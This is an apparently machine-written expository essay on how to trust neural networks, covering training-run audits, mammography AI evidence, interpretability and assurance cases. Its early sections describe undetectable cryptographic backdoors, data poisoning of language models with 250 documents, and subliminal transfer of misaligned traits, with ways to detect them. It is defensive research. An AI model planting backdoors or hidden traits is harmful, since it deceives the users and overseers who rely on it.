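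The second result does not cover large language models, and neither result shows that any company has planted such a backdoor. But if their assumptions hold, the results rule out a general method for detecting backdoors by examining finished networks, and they limit what mathematical proofs of robustness can do. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored network can be indistinguishable from a robust one, even though every input to the backdoored network has an adversarial example close to it. An efficient method for proving that the clean networks are robust would tell them apart from the backdoored ones, because no such proof exists for a backdoored network.

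The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could train the network a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. It could also add random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger. But to choose the right amount, the bank would need to know how large a change the trigger makes, and too much noise would make the network useless on honest applications.

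### Verifying a training run

The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat the run and compare the weights. For a large model this could take as much computation as the original training, so an auditor might repeat only part of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives the auditor hashes of the saved files. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved file to the next, and compares the results.

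Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the developer used unlisted data in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 50 intervals has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer used unlisted data in only one interval, the chance is 5%. The check is therefore more likely to catch large departures from the record than small ones.

Even if the developer is honest, an auditor who repeats the training may not get exactly the same network. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Processors that divide the work among thousands of parallel calculations may not always add in the same order, and small differences can grow over a long run. Developers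 can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Otherwise the auditor has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with almost equal test scores can still behave differently on unusual inputs, so matching test scores are a poor substitute for matching weights.

A developer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed algorithm, which the customer can check without repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also suits only customers who know exactly which algorithm they want and need someone else's computers to run it. A hospital that pays for a developer's expertise doesn't have an agreed algorithm to check against.

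Any such proof also has to cover the random numbers, because the second type of backdoor depends only on them. An inspector who sees them in a log can't tell that anything is wrong, so logging them is not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. In a simple version with three servers, each commits to a 0 or a 1 before seeing the others' choices, and the shared result is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. If one server is honest and chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other two do.

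### Poisoned training data

An honest developer can also end up with a backdoored network if someone else has poisoned the training data by inserting harmful examples. Language models are particularly exposed because developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on much more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

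The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their percentage. One of these experiments used fine-tuning to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

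A high percentage of trusted training data can therefore be falsely reassuring. If the 13-billion-weight model's training text consisted of documents of about 1,000 fragments each, there would be around 260 million of them. A developer could truthfully state that 99.99% came from trusted sources, and the rest would still be 26,000 documents, about a hundred times the 250 that the attack needed. Reading a sample wouldn't help much either, because reviewers who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of those 250.

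The study tested simple, easily measured behaviours, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with today's leading models. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. It is unclear whether 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or one that would survive all the later stages of training.

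Poisoning has a weakness that the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey their trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. Poisoning can plant the rule only if an efficient training procedure can learn it from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then learn it by running the same procedure.

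Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

To use this result, a defender needs many inputs already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and a hospital that suspects nothing won't have them. The result also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the random numbers, or through training inputs specially designed around the secret rule. So if access records show after an incident that outsiders could contribute data but couldn't change the weights or the training software, investigators have more reason to hope they can reconstruct the trigger.

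### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Checking the content of training examples may not be enough when another model wrote them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and then fine-tune the student on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before.

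Cloud and colleagues also transferred misaligned behaviour in this way. A reviewer who read the lists would see only numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to produce the same numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction, which also affects the student's answers about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. This also explains why the effect usually requires the student and teacher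 to come from the same base model, since different models represent concepts in different directions.

The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small adjustment to them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, full fine-tuning can change a million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

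The effect also depended on whether the questions included the standard instructions used in the student's training. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the questions included those instructions and 12.9% when they didn't.

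Other results suggest that developers shouldn't dismiss the risk. Hu and colleagues produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, by changing how they trained the student. They also selected training examples from a real dataset of human preferences. These examples made models flatter users or behave badly, even when the student was a different model from the one used to select them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the model that generates synthetic data and the prompts it receives affect which traits the student acquires. That study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so it doesn't show whether the same happens in reinforcement learning.

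A record of synthetic data should therefore name the model that wrote it and include the instructions that model received. If the instructions are missing, it may be possible to recover them. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction s that minimises

average of −log p(answer | question, s)

where p is the probability the original model gives to each answer. A tiny preference in each answer can add up to strong evidence. If each of 10,000 answers is 1% more probable under one instruction than another, the whole dataset is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times more probable.

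Searching every possible instruction is infeasible, so their method, SALVE, finds an approximate one. It first adjusts a string of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, then asks the model to put those numbers into words. In 20 trials with animal preferences, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal. A closely related earlier method got 17 right, and seven other search methods got none. SALVE also recovered the trait from some datasets that had not passed it on to a student, so it could warn developers about data before they train on it. Its success with a one-line instruction about cats doesn't show how well it would recover a trait that a teacher acquired through months of training.

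### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further than most in setting requirements for how networks are made. Their usual method for software is to trace each requirement to lines of code, which doesn't work for a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore proposed "learning assurance", which covers all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and remain robust.

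Developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component must work. They then set requirements for the data, including its accuracy, the quality of its labels, its origin, and protection against corruption during storage or transmission. They must keep separate datasets for training, adjusting the model during development, and final testing, and show that the data adequately covers the operating conditions.

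EASA describes a method of dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each. For a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway, a developer might use ten ranges of distance, four levels of light, five kinds of weather and three types of runway. This gives 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 600 boxes. An empty box reveals a gap, such as snow at dusk on a short runway. A full box may still be misleading if all its images come from the same airport on the same day. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

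The guidance is also flexible about how far back developers must trace their data. If they use open data or buy it from a supplier, they may treat a later stage as its origin, provided they explain how the source was managed. This makes the requirement practical, but a problem that arose before that stage could go undetected.

EASA does not treat this evidence as sufficient for every use. Its guidance initially excludes machine learning components from the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, because there is too little experience with the methods. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA also intends to bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use. If a network did continue to learn, evidence about its training would become outdated as soon as its weights changed.

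Learning assurance is still moving from guidance to regulation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In 2026 EASA also published a draft of its third concept paper, the last in its current plan, with comments due by August 12. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that can operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). The industry is writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish in June 2026. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development.

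### The limits of a complete record

Even a perfect record of training may not show what the network learned. The record for the first vault alarm would contain the four combinations of keys, the squared error and every change to the nine weights, but it wouldn't show whether the network compares the keys or counts them.

Outsiders rarely get anything close to a perfect record. Major AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. A hospital whose scan reader is built on a commercial model may therefore be able to trace the reader's lineage only as far as that model. Developers have reasons for secrecy, including competition and copyright lawsuits, but they could let an independent auditor examine the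 records in confidence. The hospital would then be relying on the auditor's competence and honesty as well as the developer's.

AI systems now also write much of the code that trains new models, which adds another network to the lineage. A signature on a code change can prove which account submitted it, but not that any person understood it. Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in a 1984 lecture. He showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, could secretly add a backdoor to other programs and to new copies of itself, and that reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor.

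People can at least inspect code written by an AI system, but developers may produce it faster than people can review it. Developers can record which model wrote each change and focus human review on the parts that load the data, calculate the objective and update the weights. A mistake in these parts can affect everything the network learns, and the training run may still finish without an error message.

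## Whether confidence requires human understanding

A hospital might have complete records of how a developer trained a scan reader and still not know how the network reads a scan. Its assessors must then decide whether they need to understand the network or only to know that it works. Some philosophers and testers think a good track record is enough. Others would allow only readable models in high-stakes decisions, or argue that people need to understand a system before using it in new conditions. For some properties, a mathematical proof might replace both a long track record and human understanding.

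### Trusting a good record

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. Evidence that patients improved was enough to justify both treatments. Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that neural networks need only meet the same standard.

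They add that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. These people had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group.

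In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a general version of this view called computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does can come from comparisons with known answers and experimental data, checks that a result doesn't merely reflect the model's simplifying assumptions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement.

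Durán and Jongsma also argue that a doctor needs a reason to trust the explanation tool itself, such as a second algorithm that draws a heat map to explain the first. This is a fair objection to heat maps that nobody has checked. But by the same standard, an explanation tool with a good record on networks whose behaviour is already known would deserve some trust too.

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), treats interpretability as a means to ends that people can also reach in other ways. One such end is avoiding discrimination. A hospital can compare a network's error rates for different groups of patients without knowing how the network processes a scan.

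Numan, a contributor to *The Future of Software Quality Assurance*, similarly advises testers to test AI systems from the outside, with cases modelled on real use. Numan thinks a heat map of a network's active parts means almost nothing, just as looking inside a brain never reveals a thought. The advice about realistic test cases is still good, but this view of network internals now looks too pessimistic, because researchers have since used a language model's internals to find cases in which it recognised a test without mentioning it.

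The protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 has an especially strong record. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing its next prediction. Laboratories can measure protein structures independently, which makes the record easier to trust. Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque methods for producing images of black holes only if the results can be checked independently, and they see little need for interpretability when such checks are possible.

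Even a reliable prediction doesn't determine what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Durán and Jongsma point out that one doctor might give antibiotics immediately while another waits for symptoms because of the side effects, and that both would be putting safety first. To choose, the doctors need to know how often the prediction is right and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. They would not learn either from an account of the algorithm's calculations.

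### What the Swedish mammography trial settles

A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how much a good record can establish without an explanation. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, an AI system's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and the system also helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read the X-rays without AI.

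| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

If the AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap in detection at least this large about 3% of the time. Even without an explanation of how the network recognised tumours, the trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists working with the system in this screening programme detected a larger share of cancers and raised no more false alarms.

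The trial is weaker evidence about women's health. Its figures imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it (338 against 262). But only about 11 fewer cancers were found after a clear screening with AI, and the trial could not rule out an increase of up to 18% in the rate of such cancers. Some of the additional cancers found with AI would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Researchers would need longer follow-up to learn whether women screened with AI live longer, and understanding the network wouldn't answer that question.

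### Other machines, hospitals and versions

Durán and Jongsma accept that an algorithm can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. The X-ray machine alone can make a large difference. Blum, Morant and colleagues tested a commercial system on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The system scores each examination, and the researchers flagged every examination that scored at or above a single threshold. This caught 90.5% of cancers on images from Siemens machines, 90.5% on those from GE machines, and only 65.7% on those from Philips machines.

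Lowering the threshold for the Philips images raised the figure to 77.1%. The Philips results include only 35 cancers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the system clearly gave lower scores to images from those machines. Blum and colleagues concluded that some programmes might have to stop using AI on certain machines.

Results can also change when a system moves from old images to new ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system on X-rays of 115,973 women screened in Britain in 2015 and 2016, and it detected more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites without letting its results affect patients. With a threshold based on the older images, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further checks at one screening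 service and 12.3% at another, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

In a Scottish programme, an update to the X-ray machines' software roughly tripled the recall rate of another AI system, which had not changed.

Screening programmes also decide where to set the threshold and what to do when readers disagree. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, recall rates with AI fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and rose by about 13% in a Spanish one. The difference seems to come more from these decisions than from the algorithms. A hospital that adopts the Swedish software but not the Swedish way of working may therefore get a different result.

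Software updates raise a similar problem. The Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara system (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. The update seems to have helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding, so a hospital can't simply add this improvement to the Swedish result.

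None of these discoveries required anyone to understand a network. Researchers found the problems by observing outputs, and Kelly and colleagues reduced one by moving a threshold. A hospital can find such problems the same way by running a system silently on its own patients before using it, and again after every update. But it will notice false alarms much sooner than missed cancers, because recall rates are available within weeks, while a missed tumour may go undetected for years. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers in their older images.

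### Using only models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

Cynthia Rudin points out that if an explanation matched a network's computation perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the network. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the network for 90% of patients, a doctor who relies on it for one patient doesn't know whether that patient is among the other 10%.

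An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether people will reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in ways the simple model could not capture.

Her argument applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "removing the metal marker does not change this scan's score", can be completely accurate, and a tester can check it without a readable copy of the network. The case for readable models therefore depends heavily on whether those models are accurate enough.

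Rudin has good evidence that they often are. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that these rules predict arrests within two years equally well:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male: predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and prior offences are 2-3: predict arrest
else if prior offences are more than 3: predict arrest
else: predict no arrest
```

A defendant can see that the rules predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record, and can argue that this is unfair. Readable rules are easier to challenge, though not necessarily fair, and they leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73% chance of at least one error.

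*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example from credit scoring. A single decision tree, which a person can follow as a series of simple questions, was 72.3% accurate and matched the black-box models. The proposed explanation is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict almost equally well on the same dataset, as happens for many datasets. A larger group of such models is more likely to include a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having so many models, because those with equal test scores can behave differently in use, but it also gives developers a chance to choose a model they can read.

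In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin makes this claim for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Tabular data consist of separate facts such as age and income, and outcomes are noisy when they depend partly on things the data don't record.

Interpreting a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more than choosing between algorithms, because it revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data was collected.

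Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate down. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

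Critics reply that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care. The danger came from using its answer to decide who would be at risk without that care. Defining this question clearly and testing the system on it could have prevented the mistake. But someone first had to notice that the two questions differed, and a visible weight for asthma makes that much easier.

### Images and language

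A single pixel, unlike a person's age, usually means nothing by itself, so a rule like "report a tumour if pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" would be readable but useless. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is much more accurate on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. She thinks developers can still build in some interpretability, for instance by making a network compare parts of an image with stored examples. A radiologist could then look at the examples, but would still have to trust an opaque calculation of how similar they are to the image.

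Language is harder still, because nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write code nearly as well as a large neural network. Banning unreadable models from high-stakes work would therefore mean doing without AI for many tasks. The Swedish radiologists who worked without AI found about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened than those who worked with it.

Some critics call a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", but *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) disputes this. The criticism is strong where no readable model performs well, as in mammography, but weak for credit scoring and predicting arrests, where readable models seem to lose little or no accuracy. Developers who choose a black box for these tasks should have to justify it.

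### Understanding as a guide to new conditions

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it gets in the way of two goals: making sure that a model works in new settings, and helping doctors and machines make good decisions together. The first goal is a strong reason to want understanding, because a record of success directly supports confidence only in similar conditions. When conditions change, someone has to know what the earlier success depended on to judge whether the change matters.

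Structural engineers can predict how a bridge of a new length will carry its load because they know how load, material and shape are related. They don't have to build many bridges and see how many collapse. Similarly, if researchers established that a mammography network relies on fine texture, and that one make of machine smooths this texture away, a hospital could predict poor results on that machine before testing the network on it. Without such knowledge, the hospital would have to test the network on each machine separately, and it couldn't do this for machines that haven't been built yet.

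For this argument, the hospital only needs to know which features of the images affect the network's accuracy, not what every neuron does. Post-hoc explanations may sometimes help with this. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. The hospital would still have to test such a prediction, since the theories behind radical breast surgery and beta-carotene also seemed convincing but turned out to be wrong.

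### Whether human experts are less opaque

People often trust human experts in unfamiliar conditions without understanding how those experts think. A radiologist can't describe how her brain recognises a tumour, and Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors can be responsible for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand, though the scanner is a weaker comparison because its engineers do understand it.

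The comparison with human experts is a good reply to anyone who would reject every opaque judgement, but it doesn't show that people can be confident in a network across as wide a range of situations as they can in a person. Radiologists' brains are opaque too, but people have long experience of how human skills carry over to new situations and how they fail. People know that tired radiologists make more mistakes, and that a radiologist who can read images from one machine can usually learn to read images from another.

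In the Swiss study, the radiologists originally caught 94.3% of the cancers on Philips images, where the AI did worst. This figure overstates their accuracy, because they had found most of the cancers on record. Still, their detection rate did not drop nearly as much on those images as the AI's did.

A network's errors can also spread further than a radiologist's. Its blind spot can affect every hospital that installs the same version, while a radiologist's affects the patients whose scans she reads, and a second reader may catch her mistakes. Researchers could narrow the gap in experience by testing many networks under many kinds of change. They might then learn which changes usually cause trouble, even if they didn't understand any of the networks.

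### Proof without insight

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined range. It can therefore support a stronger conclusion than the zero-failure bound, which cannot rule out failures that the tests missed. For a neural network, a typical property is that changing each pixel of a particular image by up to ε does not change the label the network assigns to it.

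One of the simplest methods, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range that must contain it. The vault alarm that counts turned keys is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose key A has turned and key B has not, but each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. Then a is between 0.9 and 1, and b is between 0 and 0.1. The alarm must sound for all such readings, so y has to stay above 0.5.

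| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 1.1 − 2 × 0 = 1.1 |

Since y can't fall below 0.7, the alarm sounds for every reading in the range. Someone who didn't know that the network counts keys could do the same calculation. Compact proofs, by contrast, use a person's explanation of a network to shorten the proof.

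If the readings can be wrong by up to 0.2, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the proof fails even though the alarm would still sound. The method combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together because both depend on a + b. A verifier can solve this by considering two cases. If a + b is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = a + b. If a + b is more than 1, then y = 2 − (a + b). In both cases, y is at least 0.8.

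Every hidden unit can double the number of cases, so verifying a network with n hidden units might mean checking 2ⁿ cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of these by calculating tighter limits and splitting into cases only where necessary, but large networks remain difficult to verify. In 2017 researchers at Stanford studied 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs. They proved that most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

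By 2022, an annual competition for verifiers included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the verifiers only had to consider tightly limited changes to the images. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights.

### Properties that people can state

Many important properties of ordinary software are easier to state exactly than those of neural networks. For example, researchers have proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The work took experts about 20 person-years, though language models can now write some proofs of this kind. Even a failed attempt at a proof may expose a bug.

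A separate program can check every step of a proof, so people don't need to understand how a model found it, but they do need to understand what it establishes. That is possible for a property like "this program never uses memory outside its own area", which has a precise meaning whatever the program is for. Nobody can define "this network never misses a tumour" as precisely, because that would require writing down which arrangements of pixels show a tumour. A verifier could prove that slightly darkening a scan never changes the network's answer, but that answer could still be wrong.

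Even when developers can't define a correct output, they can often state a useful property of the software around the network. For example, the AI that Nolla Health uses to prescribe acne treatments can choose only from a short list. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce this limit by rejecting any other prescription, and a proof that the code works would hold whatever the network did. The proof would not show that the chosen treatment suited the patient.

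### When each kind of evidence is strongest

| Situation | Most useful evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use is stable and people can correct mistakes | A good record, renewed after each change | Suggesting treatments for mild acne |
| Harm is hard to reverse and a readable model is equally accurate | The readable model, tested in its own right | Advising judges on whether to release a defendant |
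| Use changes faster than people can test it | Tested knowledge of what the system's accuracy depends on | Reading scans from a succession of new machines |
| People can state the required property exactly | A proof | Keeping a drug pump below a maximum dose |

An AI builds a track record partly by making mistakes, so it matters whether the harm can be reversed. If an AI recommends an unsuitable skin cream, a doctor can change the prescription and the developer can learn from the error. But if a single mistake could kill many people, the acceptable failure rate may be too low to establish by testing, and nobody can responsibly wait for failures to occur in use.

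In the hardest cases, the use keeps changing, the harm is irreversible, and nobody can state the required property or build a readable model. An AI agent with free control of a power grid would be an example. Understanding would be most valuable in these cases, but tools can't yet provide enough of it. Assessors can sometimes make such a case easier by restricting the use. They might allow the agent only to recommend actions, require an engineer to approve each one, and have simple, verified software block any command that would overload a power line.

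## Combining the evidence in a decision to deploy

A hospital deciding whether to use a neural network that reads X-rays may have test results, heat maps, findings about the network's internals and a signed training record. Each bears on a different question, so the hospital needs a way to combine them. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. European engineers have used safety cases for decades, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

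### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is a tree with one overall claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a strict way to build one. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the test oracle is sound". An argument is an explanation of why some evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

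Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible. For example, engineers might argue that their testing is sound because the oracle and the procedure are sound and they tested the software people will use. The conclusion follows only if nothing else can make the testing unsound. The engineers have to state that as a "side claim" and find evidence for it too.

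A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose the engineers checked their oracle on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed since. The old check is weak evidence about the oracle today. This undercuts the argument without showing that the oracle is wrong. A recorded case of the oracle accepting a wrong answer would contradict the claim.

To judge how much a piece of evidence e supports a claim c, assessors can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give this measure:

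support = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose reviewers study a network's heat maps and find no sign of a shortcut. They find none in 95% of networks without shortcuts and in 10% of those that rely on a visible marker. As evidence that the network doesn't use a marker, the clean review scores (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.81. If they miss the shortcut in 80% of networks that rely on a blurred background, the review scores only 0.09 as evidence against that shortcut. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend making the comparison informally, because people can seldom justify exact probabilities.

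The people building the case have to address every defeater they find by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or knowingly accepting it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the method doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two hospitals with the same evidence could therefore make different decisions, although each would have to show where it relied on judgement.

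### An assurance case for an X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to move X-rays that may show pneumonia to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital claims that, for the next year, version 4 of the classifier will move at least 90% of pneumonia cases to the front, and that any case it misses will wait no more than 24 hours. The hospital supports this overall claim with five smaller ones.

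| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases on X-rays like the hospital's present ones | It found 380 of 400 confirmed cases | The radiologists who confirmed the cases may overlook the same kinds of pneumonia |
| Reliance: it uses signs in the lungs, so a change of markers or machines won't matter | Heat maps suggested what to test; removing markers, disabling the activations that detect them and imitating other machines barely changed its scores | New machines may differ in a way that nobody imitated |
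| Genesis: the hospital received the version it tested, which had not trained on the test X-rays and which nobody had tampered with | Matching hashes, a comparison of patient lists, access logs and a repeat of part of the training | The supplier of the base model kept its own records secret |
| Backstop: a radiologist reads every X-ray within 24 hours | Tests of the queue software and a month of timing records | Staff may fall behind during a winter outbreak |
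| Monitoring: the hospital will notice if accuracy drops | Monthly checks on new cases, and a full retest after every update | One month may bring too few cases to reveal a drop |

The hospital also needs a side claim that these five cover every way the overall claim could be false. It might support this with a review of possible hazards. A defeater would be that the review left out children, whose X-rays look different.

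With 20 misses in 400 cases, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most about 7% of similar cases, which is within the 10% it allows.

Without interpretability evidence, the hospital could not support the reliance claim, but the accuracy claim would still hold because the test result doesn't depend on knowing how the classifier works. If the hospital planned to replace two X-ray machines during the year, though, it would have no good reason to expect the same accuracy on the new ones. It could limit the overall claim to its present machines and test each new machine before using it. In this example, interpretability evidence supports a broader claim, but the hospital could use extra testing instead.

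Without evidence about the classifier's genesis, the genesis claim would fail and the accuracy claim would also be weaker. Suppose half of the 400 test X-rays had been in the training data, and the classifier classified all of those correctly because it had memorized them. It would then have missed 20 of only 200 new cases, and its true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

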